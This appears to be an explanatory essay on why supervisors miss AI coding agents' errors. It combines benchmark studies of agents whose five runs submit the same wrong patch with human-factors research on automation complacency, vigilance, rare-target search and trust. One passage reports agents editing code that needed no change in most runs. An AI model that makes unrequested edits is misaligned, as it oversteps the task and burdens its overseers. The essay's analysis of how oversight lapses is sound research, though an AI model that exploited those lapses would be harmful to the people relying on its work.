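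| | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five submitted patches, all wrong | Share of failed runs on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Sonnet** | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Mehta calls a task a *silent semantic failure* if the agent submits a patch in all five runs but none of the patches passes. GPT-5 had 19 such tasks. A team that monitored only whether the agent finished its work would have seen a perfect record and ranked GPT-5 above Gemini, even though Gemini fixed more bugs.

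Gemini's failures were often easier to notice. In all five runs on a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, it repeated the same search commands until it ran out of steps. This was as consistent as any silent failure, but the job was clearly unfinished. Claude and GPT-5 fixed the same bug every time.

For most tasks, either all five runs succeeded or none did. Like Claude's, the other models' wrong patches for a task were close in meaning. The four models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for patches from unrelated tasks. These scores are limited evidence of a repeated misreading, because any two patches for the same bug are likely to change the same part of the code. The Astropy patches are more direct evidence.

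Mehta then tried two instructions that might have prevented misreadings. With the first, which required the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan before editing anything, Claude's success rate went from 65.2 to 64.8 per cent and GPT-5's from 44.4 to 46.0 per cent. With the second, which required GPT-5 to write a failing test first, its success rate went from 44.4 to 44.0 per cent. Its silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16, but the instruction helped on three projects and hurt on two. An agent that has misread a report can easily repeat the misreading in its plan or test.

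A further experiment tested whether agents could recognise that there was nothing to do. For ten of the tasks, Mehta applied the official fix before giving the agent the original bug report. The right response was to leave the code alone, but every model edited it in 60 to 90 per cent of runs. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) found the same behaviour in newer models, with unnecessary edits in 35 to 65 per cent of cases. An instruction that presented leaving the code alone as a success reduced these edits. However, with this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made changes in only 19 per cent of cases on some code that was still faulty, and GPT-5.4 mini in only 6 per cent.

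### When the tests are wrong

Some of the 19 silent failures may have been correct patches that faulty tests rejected. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which it chose because its o3 model did not solve them reliably in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks. One task required a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name would fail.

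This kind of fault is a particular problem for research on consistency, because a test that rejects correct patches will reject them on every run and make the task look consistent-wrong. Such tasks are likely to be overrepresented among Mehta's silent failures, especially among the eight tasks that no model solved. The true number of silent failures is therefore probably lower than the number in the table, though the audit can't be used to estimate by how much.

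Tests can also be too lenient. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8 per cent of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests were incorrect. Such patches would make an agent look more accurate than it was, and if the agent repeated the errors, they would count as consistent successes.

Models may also have seen the answers during training. OpenAI got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the exact lines that the official patch removes for the Astropy bug that Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed to fix five times. Seeing the answers should raise scores, so it cannot easily explain the failures.

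Newer models have since replaced all four in Mehta's study, and its failure rates are out of date. OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It estimates that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

### Settling too early

If agents go wrong by fixing on one interpretation too soon, signs of this might be visible inside the model before a run ends. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for these signs by running Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and comparing its internal activity at the fourth step. When the activity was more alike across a question's runs, the runs tended to vary less in length. Much of this came from runs having read the same documents.

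The similarity did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 on questions the agent mostly got right and 0.93 on those where it mostly gave the same wrong answer, a difference that could be chance. Of the 100 questions, the agent got 64 right in all ten runs and 23 wrong in all ten. But those counts depend on strict matching of wording. With more lenient matching, the standard agent scored 92 per cent in a later part of the study. Many of the 23 may therefore have been right answers in different words, which weakens the comparison between the two groups.

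Mehta and Datta also told the agent at the third step to commit to a strategy. The length of its runs varied 28 per cent less than when it received equally long neutral text, but the reduction compared with the standard agent was smaller and uncertain. Accuracy was 91 per cent with the instruction and 90 per cent with the neutral text. They use the term *premature commitment* only when settling on an approach prevents a useful correction, which their experiment could not observe directly.

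### When different models agree

Asking a second model is a stronger check than running the same model again, provided that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of questions and, when both are wrong, give the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 96 per cent of the time. If each model is wrong on half the questions the other gets wrong, this falls to 92 per cent.

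The 60 per cent figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Models picking wrong options at random would have agreed one time in three. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, two good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

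Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Surprising events push every forecaster's error in the same direction, but people face the same surprises, so these events alone probably don't explain the difference.

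A second model may still expose some of an agent's consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6 per cent of one model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for a model from another company. In Mehta's coding study, seven tasks produced silent failures in at least three of the four models, but 16 did so in only one, so a second model might have exposed those failures.

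In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much this diversity helps. They collected programs from 12 models for 224 problems and had groups of programs vote on each output. Groups of five raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, they achieved only 24 per cent of that possible improvement. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made only a small one.

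Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and often failed on the same inputs. This time, coding agents from several companies wrote 48 programs that passed an initial check. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is far too large when the points lie almost in a line.

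Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a group of three on an average of 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group failed on more than 419. But almost every group that failed did so on about 419 inputs, most likely because two of its three programs had made the same mistake about the circle.

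## Do people watch steady automation less closely?

People seem to watch automation less closely when its success rate is high and steady, at least while they have other work to do. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulations, and the best-known experiment is more than thirty years old.

### The 1993 experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they had to keep a target in the centre of a window with a joystick, switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watch four gauges for faults, all at the same time. The computer did most of the gauge monitoring, and participants had to step in only when it missed a fault.

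*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the main experiment with 24 participants, describes the method in more detail. In each fault, a gauge's pointer drifted away from its normal position. There were 16 faults every ten minutes, at unpredictable times. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key. After that, the pointer returned to normal by itself, so a participant who had overlooked the fault got no sign of having done so.

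The groups differed only in how many faults the computer caught:

| | Faults caught by the computer in ten minutes | Success rate | Faults left for the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant, high** | 14 of 16 | 87.5% | 2 |
| **Constant, low** | 9 of 16 | 56.25% | 7 |
| **Variable** | 14 and 9 of 16, alternating | 87.5% and 56.25%, alternating | 2 and 7, alternating |

Participants caught 82 per cent of the computer's failures when its success rate alternated, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. The difference could have been chance in the first ten minutes, but it was statistically significant in every later ten-minute block. The variable group's detection rate passed 80 per cent after about 40 minutes, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then caught more faults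 than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

The computer caught an average of 72 per cent of faults in both the constant and the variable conditions. At these detection rates, about 19 per cent of all faults would get past both the computer and the person when the success rate was constant, compared with 5 per cent when it varied.

Parasuraman and colleagues checked several other explanations. The groups had been equally good at spotting faults in practice without automation, so the variable group did not simply contain better observers. That group also did as well as the others on the joystick and fuel tasks, so it had not neglected those tasks to watch the gauges. The number of failures did not seem to matter either, because people with constant low reliability did no better than people with constant high reliability, even though they had seven failures to find every ten minutes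 instead of two.

The instructions may have lowered everyone's detection rate. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the monitoring was automated, but also to catch any fault that the automation missed. A participant who seldom looked at the gauges was therefore partly following instructions. But both groups heard the same instructions, so they can't explain the difference between the groups.

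In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all the failures, whether the success rate was constant or variable.

### What "constant" meant

The automation in the constant groups was steady only in its success rate. It did not treat similar faults alike, and participants could not predict which ones it would miss. Rabanser and colleagues score the outcome consistency of AI agents from 0 to 1. If the automation's misses had been random, the version with the low success rate would have scored 0.02 on this measure, about the same as a coin toss, and the version with the high success rate would have scored 0.56.

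The experiment is therefore evidence about agents with a steady success rate, not agents that repeat their outputs. It suggests that a supervisor would miss more failures by an agent that got the same share of tasks right every month than by one whose share varied from month to month.

Even the better automation in the experiment failed 12 times an hour, while a good agent might go for days without a serious error. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that the same problem could arise with automation that was right at least 99 per cent of the time, but they did not test this.

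### Repeating the experiment

Two researchers at the University of Toronto later repeated the main experiment with 24 participants, six in each of four groups, and tracked their eye movements. People whose automation had a constant high success rate again caught the fewest failures. But people whose automation had a constant low rate caught about as many as those whose automation alternated, which contradicts the original result. The researchers had followed the published method as closely as they could, and suspected that some undocumented detail of the procedure differed.

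In the 1993 experiment, an unchanging success rate was enough to lower detection, even when the automation was plainly bad. In the Toronto version, the rate had to be both unchanging and high. With six people in a group, either result could be due to chance. Both experiments found lower detection when the automation was steady and usually right, the combination that most resembles a good AI agent.

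The Toronto researchers also compared only the ten-minute blocks in which the automation caught 14 of 16 faults. People whose automation alternated still did better, although they had just as few failures to find. One possible reason is that they had usually just been through ten minutes with seven failures and were still alert.

The eye tracker gave more direct evidence of how closely people watched. People with the constant high rate went longer between looks at the gauges than anyone else, and participants who left longer gaps tended to catch fewer failures. But the gaps grew only during the first half-hour and then began to shrink, which is partly why researchers disagree about whether to call this behaviour complacency.

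In the original display the gauges were away from the centre of the screen, so participants might have missed failures simply because they were looking elsewhere. Moving the gauges to the centre in a later experiment did not remove the effect. In another experiment, which varied the automation's success rate, people caught more failures when the automation was worse, as in Toronto. Even then, they caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

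A later meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task was automated. As automation did more of the work, routine performance improved, but performance after a failure got worse. This supports the general worry about handing work to machines. However, the experiments did not vary how steady the automation's results were, so they do not settle whether a steady success rate makes the problem worse.

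### A single failure

People who supervise good automation may see only one failure in a long time. Such rare failures are hard to study because each participant provides only one hit or miss. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used the same kind of flight simulation, but the automation failed just once in a 30-minute session. People who also had the joystick and fuel tasks were worse at catching this failure than people who watched for engine faults without automation. They were also more likely to catch it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

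People who had only the engine gauges to watch caught the failure equally well early and late, which agrees with the 1993 finding that competing tasks matter. But a third group, which did only a simple visual vigilance task, also did worse towards the end. Detection can therefore get worse within half an hour even when people have only one task and no automation is involved.

A test of automated driving produced a similar result. Twenty people drove a simulated car that controlled its own speed and its distance from the car ahead. In an emergency, the automation malfunctioned, and the driver had to take over to avoid getting dangerously close. Only half of the drivers took over. Some of the others may have noticed the problem but expected the car to correct itself, so the result is better evidence that people rely on automation than that they fail to watch it.

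### Experts and practice

Most participants in these experiments were not professionals, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that people who monitor machines for a living have the same problem. Experiments had found complacency in experts, including pilots and air traffic controllers, as well as in novices. These findings do not show that experts miss as many failures as novices do.

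Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Someone who practises with automation that is usually right will mostly see it being right, so more practice may strengthen the expectation that makes them complacent.

Nearly all the evidence in the review came from people doing several tasks at once. Supervisors of AI agents often work this way, since one reason to use an agent is to do something else in the meantime. Someone who only checks an agent's work might do considerably better.

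### An experiment that found no effect

Thackray and Touchstone had looked for the same problem before the 1993 experiment and found almost no sign of it (*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 1989). Forty students watched a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft for two hours. One of their jobs was to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half had a computer aid that alerted them to these cases, and the researchers warned them that it would miss a few.

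The aid missed two of the 24 cases, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. Students with the aid caught these 35 times out of 40 (20 people with two cases each), and students without it caught them 36 times out of 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected students with the aid to overlook them more often. Boredom ratings roughly doubled over the two hours in both groups, so the session was evidently dull enough to test vigilance.

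With so few cases, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 14 percentage points either way. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but probably not one as large as the 49-point gap between the groups in 1993. Unlike the 1993 experiment, however, Thackray and Touchstone's compared people with and without automation, and did not vary how steady the automation's success rate was.

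The tasks may also explain why the results differ. The students used a joystick only to mark aircraft when they responded to an event, so they had no continuous steering or fuel task to distract them. They also had to watch, without help from the aid, for a second type of event, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. To find the Xs they had to keep looking at the altitudes of all 16 aircraft, and those altitudes also revealed conflicts. In the 1993 experiment, a participant who stopped looking at the gauges could still do the other tasks well.

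If this explanation is right, people may keep watching automation closely when another part of their job requires them to use the same information. For instance, an editor who has to rewrite an agent's report for a new audience would read every paragraph and might notice an error that someone who only had to approve it would miss.

### Is the first failure the hardest to catch?

Someone who has never seen a machine fail may be especially slow to notice when it does. In the air traffic experiment, students with the aid took an average of 28 seconds to spot the first conflict it missed, compared with 14 seconds for students without the aid. For the last conflict it missed, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

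The aid therefore delayed students most at its first failure, but all of them caught it. Every miss came in the final half-hour, when five of the 20 students with the aid and four of the 20 without it overlooked the conflict. A delay can matter as much as a miss if two aircraft are approaching each other or an agent is about to delete a database, but 14 seconds hardly matters if the supervisor has until the next morning to check a report.

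Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied the effect of experience more directly. Their participants supervised a simulated system with an aid that identified faults and recommended responses. The groups differed in how long they used the aid before it failed, and in whether that failure was their first or second. Failures affected trust and complacency more strongly than correct recommendations did. On this evidence, noticing one failure could undo some of the effect of a long run of successes.

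People also miss failures after the first one. In the 1993 experiment, even the constant high group had two failures every ten minutes, yet its detection rate stayed low throughout the 100 minutes of automation. This may be partly because a failure can warn people only if they notice it. At a detection rate of 33 per cent, a participant with 12 failures an hour would notice about four, and the other eight would look like correct operation. Similarly, the first error that a supervisor notices in an agent's work may not be the first one the agent has made.

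### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The same pattern may have contributed to a real accident. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

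About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type, but the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. The manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimated positions. The ship drifted off course by about half a nautical mile an hour until it ran aground the following evening.

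The officers marked the ship's position on a chart every hour, but always took it from the same GPS receiver. They also relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same speed and heading, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. An agent that misreads a bug report in all five runs gives its supervisor the same kind of false reassurance.

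A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, could have revealed the error. The navigator and the chief officer testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The officers had other warnings too. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar where he expected the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but did not confirm by eye which buoy it was. It probably marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. When lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water ahead, the second officer took no action.

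The navigation system had worked well for three and a half years. The NTSB wrote that the officers "may have believed" this record made it unnecessary to check a second source. It named their overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, faults in the design and operating procedures of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings.

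Some details fit poorly with the idea that years of success had made everyone careless. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, had joined the company only on 1 May and had stood watch alone for less than three weeks. If the system's long record influenced him, he must have learned of it mostly from colleagues. The GPS had also failed before. When it did, the radar map usually jumped about and the position alarm sounded, so the officers had some reason to expect obvious signs if it failed again, but this failure gave almost no warning.

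An accident report can establish the sequence of events with some confidence. Here, the ship's automatic log recorded a false course and speed from shortly after the antenna failed. The officers' beliefs are harder to establish, because the evidence is mainly their own testimony after an expensive accident. The NTSB also cited the 1993 experiment when it explained their behaviour, so its explanation is not independent support for the experiment. Investigators had no comparison group, because safe voyages don't produce accident reports. Other crews may have checked their GPS just as seldom and arrived safely because the cable held.

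## Why does attention fall when failures are rare?

Psychologists have proposed at least six explanations, and several may be true at once. Most require only that failures be rare or the session long, so a supervisor can start missing errors even when the agent is inconsistent. Of the others, one depends on a steady success rate and another on predictable behaviour.

### Other work

People with several tasks look most often at the ones that need their attention, so they look less often at a machine that rarely fails. Parasuraman and Manzey's review treats this shift of attention as central to complacency, which would explain why the problem appears mainly when people have competing tasks.

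A small change in how often someone checks the gauges can have a large effect on how many faults they catch. In the 1993 flight simulation, each fault stayed visible for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every T seconds, where T is at least 10, and recognised every fault they saw would catch 10/T of the faults. On this simplified account, a detection rate of 33 per cent corresponds to a glance every 30 seconds, and a rate of 82 per cent to a glance about every 12 seconds.

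Eye tracking suggests that professionals' attention falls too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of a future system in which pilots would share responsibility for decisions. A computer aid warned the controllers of conflicts between aircraft, but eventually failed to warn of one. Fewer controllers caught that conflict than when they worked without the aid, and those who missed it had looked at the radar display less.

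People can miss a fault even when they are looking in the right place. In another flight simulation, researchers drew the gauges on top of the steering window, so people had them in view while steering. They still missed faults when a computer was supposed to be monitoring the gauges for them, probably because their attention was on the steering. Similarly, a record that a supervisor opened an agent's patch and scrolled to the end is poor evidence that they read it.

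If this explanation is right, supervisors will neglect a reliable agent most when they are busy. This will happen even if the agent's runs do not resemble one another, because supervisors only have to learn that looking away usually does no harm.

### A fixed first impression

The psychologist Ellen Langer uses the term *premature cognitive commitment* for an impression that someone accepts without much thought and then fails to revise. In an experiment by Benzion Chanowitz and Langer, people read about an invented perceptual disorder, and a sham test later indicated that they had it. Those who had read that the disorder was rare, and had no particular reason to think about it, did worse on a later task than those who had read that it was common or had been asked to imagine how they would cope with it.

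Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 1993 that people whose automation behaves the same way from the start decide early how good it is and stop reconsidering. If the success rate keeps changing, no single judgment stays accurate for long. This would explain their most puzzling result, that people also missed many failures when the automation was consistently bad.

The Toronto experiment counts against this explanation, because participants monitored constantly bad automation fairly well. The explanation also fits poorly with the finding that one failure can undo some of the effect of many successes, since a fixed impression should be harder to change. Finally, Chanowitz and Langer's experiment concerned people's beliefs about themselves, which may work differently from beliefs about a fuel gauge.

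Simpler learning may be enough to produce the same pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulation of a human operator, built as a network of simple connected units. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, the difference between constant and variable automation, and the effect of handing control back to the operator from time to time. The 1993 results are therefore not strong evidence for Langer's idea in particular, although the simulation does not prove that people learn this way.

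If supervisors make a premature commitment to their first impression of an agent, their first weeks with it should affect their opinion more than later weeks do. A supervisor who began with a run of easy tasks would still think too highly of the agent when the tasks became harder, while one who saw several failures early would stay more careful, even if both agents had the same overall success rate.

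### Long sessions

Attention also declines the longer a person monitors something. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each later half-hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

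Researchers disagree about why attention falls when failures are rare. Some argue that constant watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. Others argue that it is so monotonous that people start thinking about something else. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The sustained attention paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible because the brain systems that support attention naturally fluctuate. They point out that even soldiers and experienced meditators have lapses, and they advise designing systems around this limit instead of trying to overcome it with training or willpower.

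Their paper is a theoretical commentary, and even if lapses are inevitable, the number of errors they cause depends heavily on the task. Mackworth's double jumps were so quick that a brief lapse was enough to miss one. An error in an agent's report stays on the page, so a reader whose mind wanders can go back a paragraph. Watching an agent click through a live database is much closer to Mackworth's test.

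The vigilance decrement cannot explain the main result of 1993. Both groups worked for the same length of time, yet the group with variable automation improved during the experiment. The decrement predicts only that the supervisor of a steady agent will catch fewer errors late in a long session, as would the supervisor of an erratic agent whose errors were equally rare and equally hard to see.

### Expecting to find nothing

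In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task loosely modelled on airport screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. The images were no harder to search, so the rarity of the tools must have caused the extra misses, a result known as the *prevalence effect*.

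Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such errors, separates two possible causes. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell images with a target from images without one. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. Someone with a higher criterion misses more targets but raises fewer false alarms.

Changing the criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. Suppose the evidence in each image varies along a bell curve, and the curve for images with a target lies d′ standard deviations above the curve for images without one. If a share p of images contain a target, the criterion that gives the fewest errors overall is

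c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

measured from the midpoint between the two curves. When p is one half, c is 0. When p is 0.01 and d′ is 3, c is about 1.5. The table applies both criteria to 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a weapon.

| | Weapons missed (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion suited to weapons in half of all bags** | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| **Criterion suited to weapons in 1 bag in 100** | 5.1 | 1.2 | 6 |

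The higher criterion removes nine-tenths of the errors, but the screener then misses half the weapons. This imaginary screener pays full attention throughout and is equally sensitive in both rows. The problem is counting a missed weapon as no worse than an unnecessary bag search.

Real searchers shift in the same direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion was an average of 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true average is probably lower. Most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of images. Very few went below 1 per cent, although cancers in screening and a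 good agent's serious errors are likely to be that rare.

The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A supervisor gets similar feedback whenever an agent's work passes its tests after approval. Without feedback, the effect can reverse in some sorting tasks, where people start to include things they would previously have left out as real examples of a category become rarer. By analogy, a supervisor who never learned whether their objections were justified might begin to flag harmless oddities in an agent's work.

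People can miss a very rare kind of target even when they often find other kinds. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these items 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a supervisor who often catches an agent's formatting mistakes could easily overlook an invented figure that appears in one report in a thousand.

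### Haste and wandering minds

Some misses seem to happen because people answer too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, which reduced the number of missed targets. The searchers had apparently noticed many of the rare targets but had already pressed the usual key. In later experiments with simulated X-ray images of luggage, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves, so haste is only part of the explanation.

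Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials. The T appeared in 10 per cent of trials for one group and in half for the other. They followed a quarter of the trials with a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, how common the targets were added little to the prediction of who would miss one.

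Dewis and colleagues were surprised by this, and they do not claim that mind wandering is the only cause. Their caution is justified, because the best statistical models were only slightly better than the alternatives and researchers cannot randomly assign people to daydream. The link between rare targets and more mind wandering was also clear only on trials that contained a target. If long runs of empty trials bored people, the link should have appeared on the empty trials too.

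The experiment also gave people no feedback, because the researchers did not want them to connect their daydreams with their mistakes. Caruso and colleagues found that the change in criterion is smallest under these conditions, so mind wandering may account for a larger share of the mistakes in this experiment than it would elsewhere. A break might help a supervisor whose mind has wandered, but one who is paying attention and demands too much evidence needs a reason to lower their criterion.

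Neither cause requires an agent's runs to be alike. If an agent failed in a different way each time, but only once in 200 tasks, its supervisor would still come to expect no failures. That expectation might even be harder to correct, because the supervisor could not learn what a typical failure looked like.

### Learning the odds from experience

A supervisor who checks an agent's report pays a small, certain cost in time. Skipping the check usually costs nothing but occasionally costs a great deal. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave students gambles with this structure. One was a choice between:

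- a certain loss of 3 points
- a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 points, and otherwise no loss.

The gamble loses 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Half the students read a description of the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample results before making one choice for real money. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who learned the odds by clicking.

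Much of the difference came from how little the second group sampled. Across the six problems in the study, students typically clicked about 15 times before deciding, or seven or eight times per button. The chance of seeing no loss in seven tries is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. Twelve of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 chose the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

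Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that small samples explain almost all of people's apparent neglect of rare events. In their version of the experiment, 46 students estimated the odds after sampling, and their estimates closely matched the frequencies they had seen. Most of their choices then fitted prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice, in which people give rare events too much weight. On this view, the students seemed to disregard the rare loss because they had seen too little of it.

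Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even without sampling error. In the largest review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between described and experienced odds, but a gap remained when sampling error was almost absent.

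One possible reason for the remainder is that people rely most on recent results, which are unlikely to include a rare event. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, the second half of a student's samples predicted 75 per cent of final choices, while the first half predicted 59 per cent. Wulff and colleagues found this reliance on recent results only when people decided when to stop sampling, so it may not apply to a supervisor whose employer sets the number of checks.

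If attention falls only because supervisors see small samples, telling them an agent's true error rate should largely solve the problem. But people who know the odds can still come to prefer a gamble once they experience its results. When they choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they tend to take the certain loss at first, then prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. A warning about rare errors could similarly wear off after a few uneventful days.

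These experiments suggest that supervisors of a steady agent, or of any agent that rarely fails, will skip more checks as they gain experience and become careful again for a while after a failure. If an agent makes a serious error in one report out of 50, there is a 67 per cent chance that the first 20 reports a supervisor reads will contain no serious errors.

### Trust and predictable errors

Trust is the explanation most directly related to consistent behaviour. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996) had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where they could control a pump by hand or leave it on automatic. Muir and Moray made some of the pump's errors constant, so that it was always off by the same amount, and others unpredictable. In their review, Lee and See report that a small unpredictable error harmed trust more than a large constant one.

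This makes sense if the operator knows about the error. If a pump always delivers 10 per cent too little, the operator can easily correct for it by asking for more. A supervisor can likewise work around an agent that always writes dates in the American order. The experiment does not cover constant errors that nobody has noticed, which are more dangerous.

Trust in the pump depended mainly on how competent people thought it was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same pump, but not to separate equipment. People might therefore distrust an agent's calculations because it formatted a table badly. Polished output would avoid that loss of trust even if the calculations were wrong.

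Muir and Moray found that people monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, but across the research as a whole, ratings of trust predict monitoring only weakly. For example, someone may trust a machine completely but still check every result because the rules require it. A supervisor's stated trust in an agent is therefore a poor measure of how closely they watch it.

Trust predicts that a supervisor will keep more confidence in an agent that repeats a known mistake than in one that makes smaller mistakes at random. But the supervisor may not miss more of the first agent's errors, since they already know what to look for.

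### Is "complacency" a fair word?

Sidney Dekker and colleagues object to the word *complacency* itself, which they call a folk label. In their view, it replaces one vague term with another, such as overconfidence, without breaking either into measurable parts. An investigator can also apply it after almost any accident, since someone who failed to notice a problem will always look complacent in hindsight.

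Accident reports give this criticism some force. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, reports that British rail investigators analysed accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 and found complacency and overfamiliarity in 75 per cent of cases, more than any other factor. Investigators can learn little from a factor this common unless they also know how often it was present when nothing went wrong.

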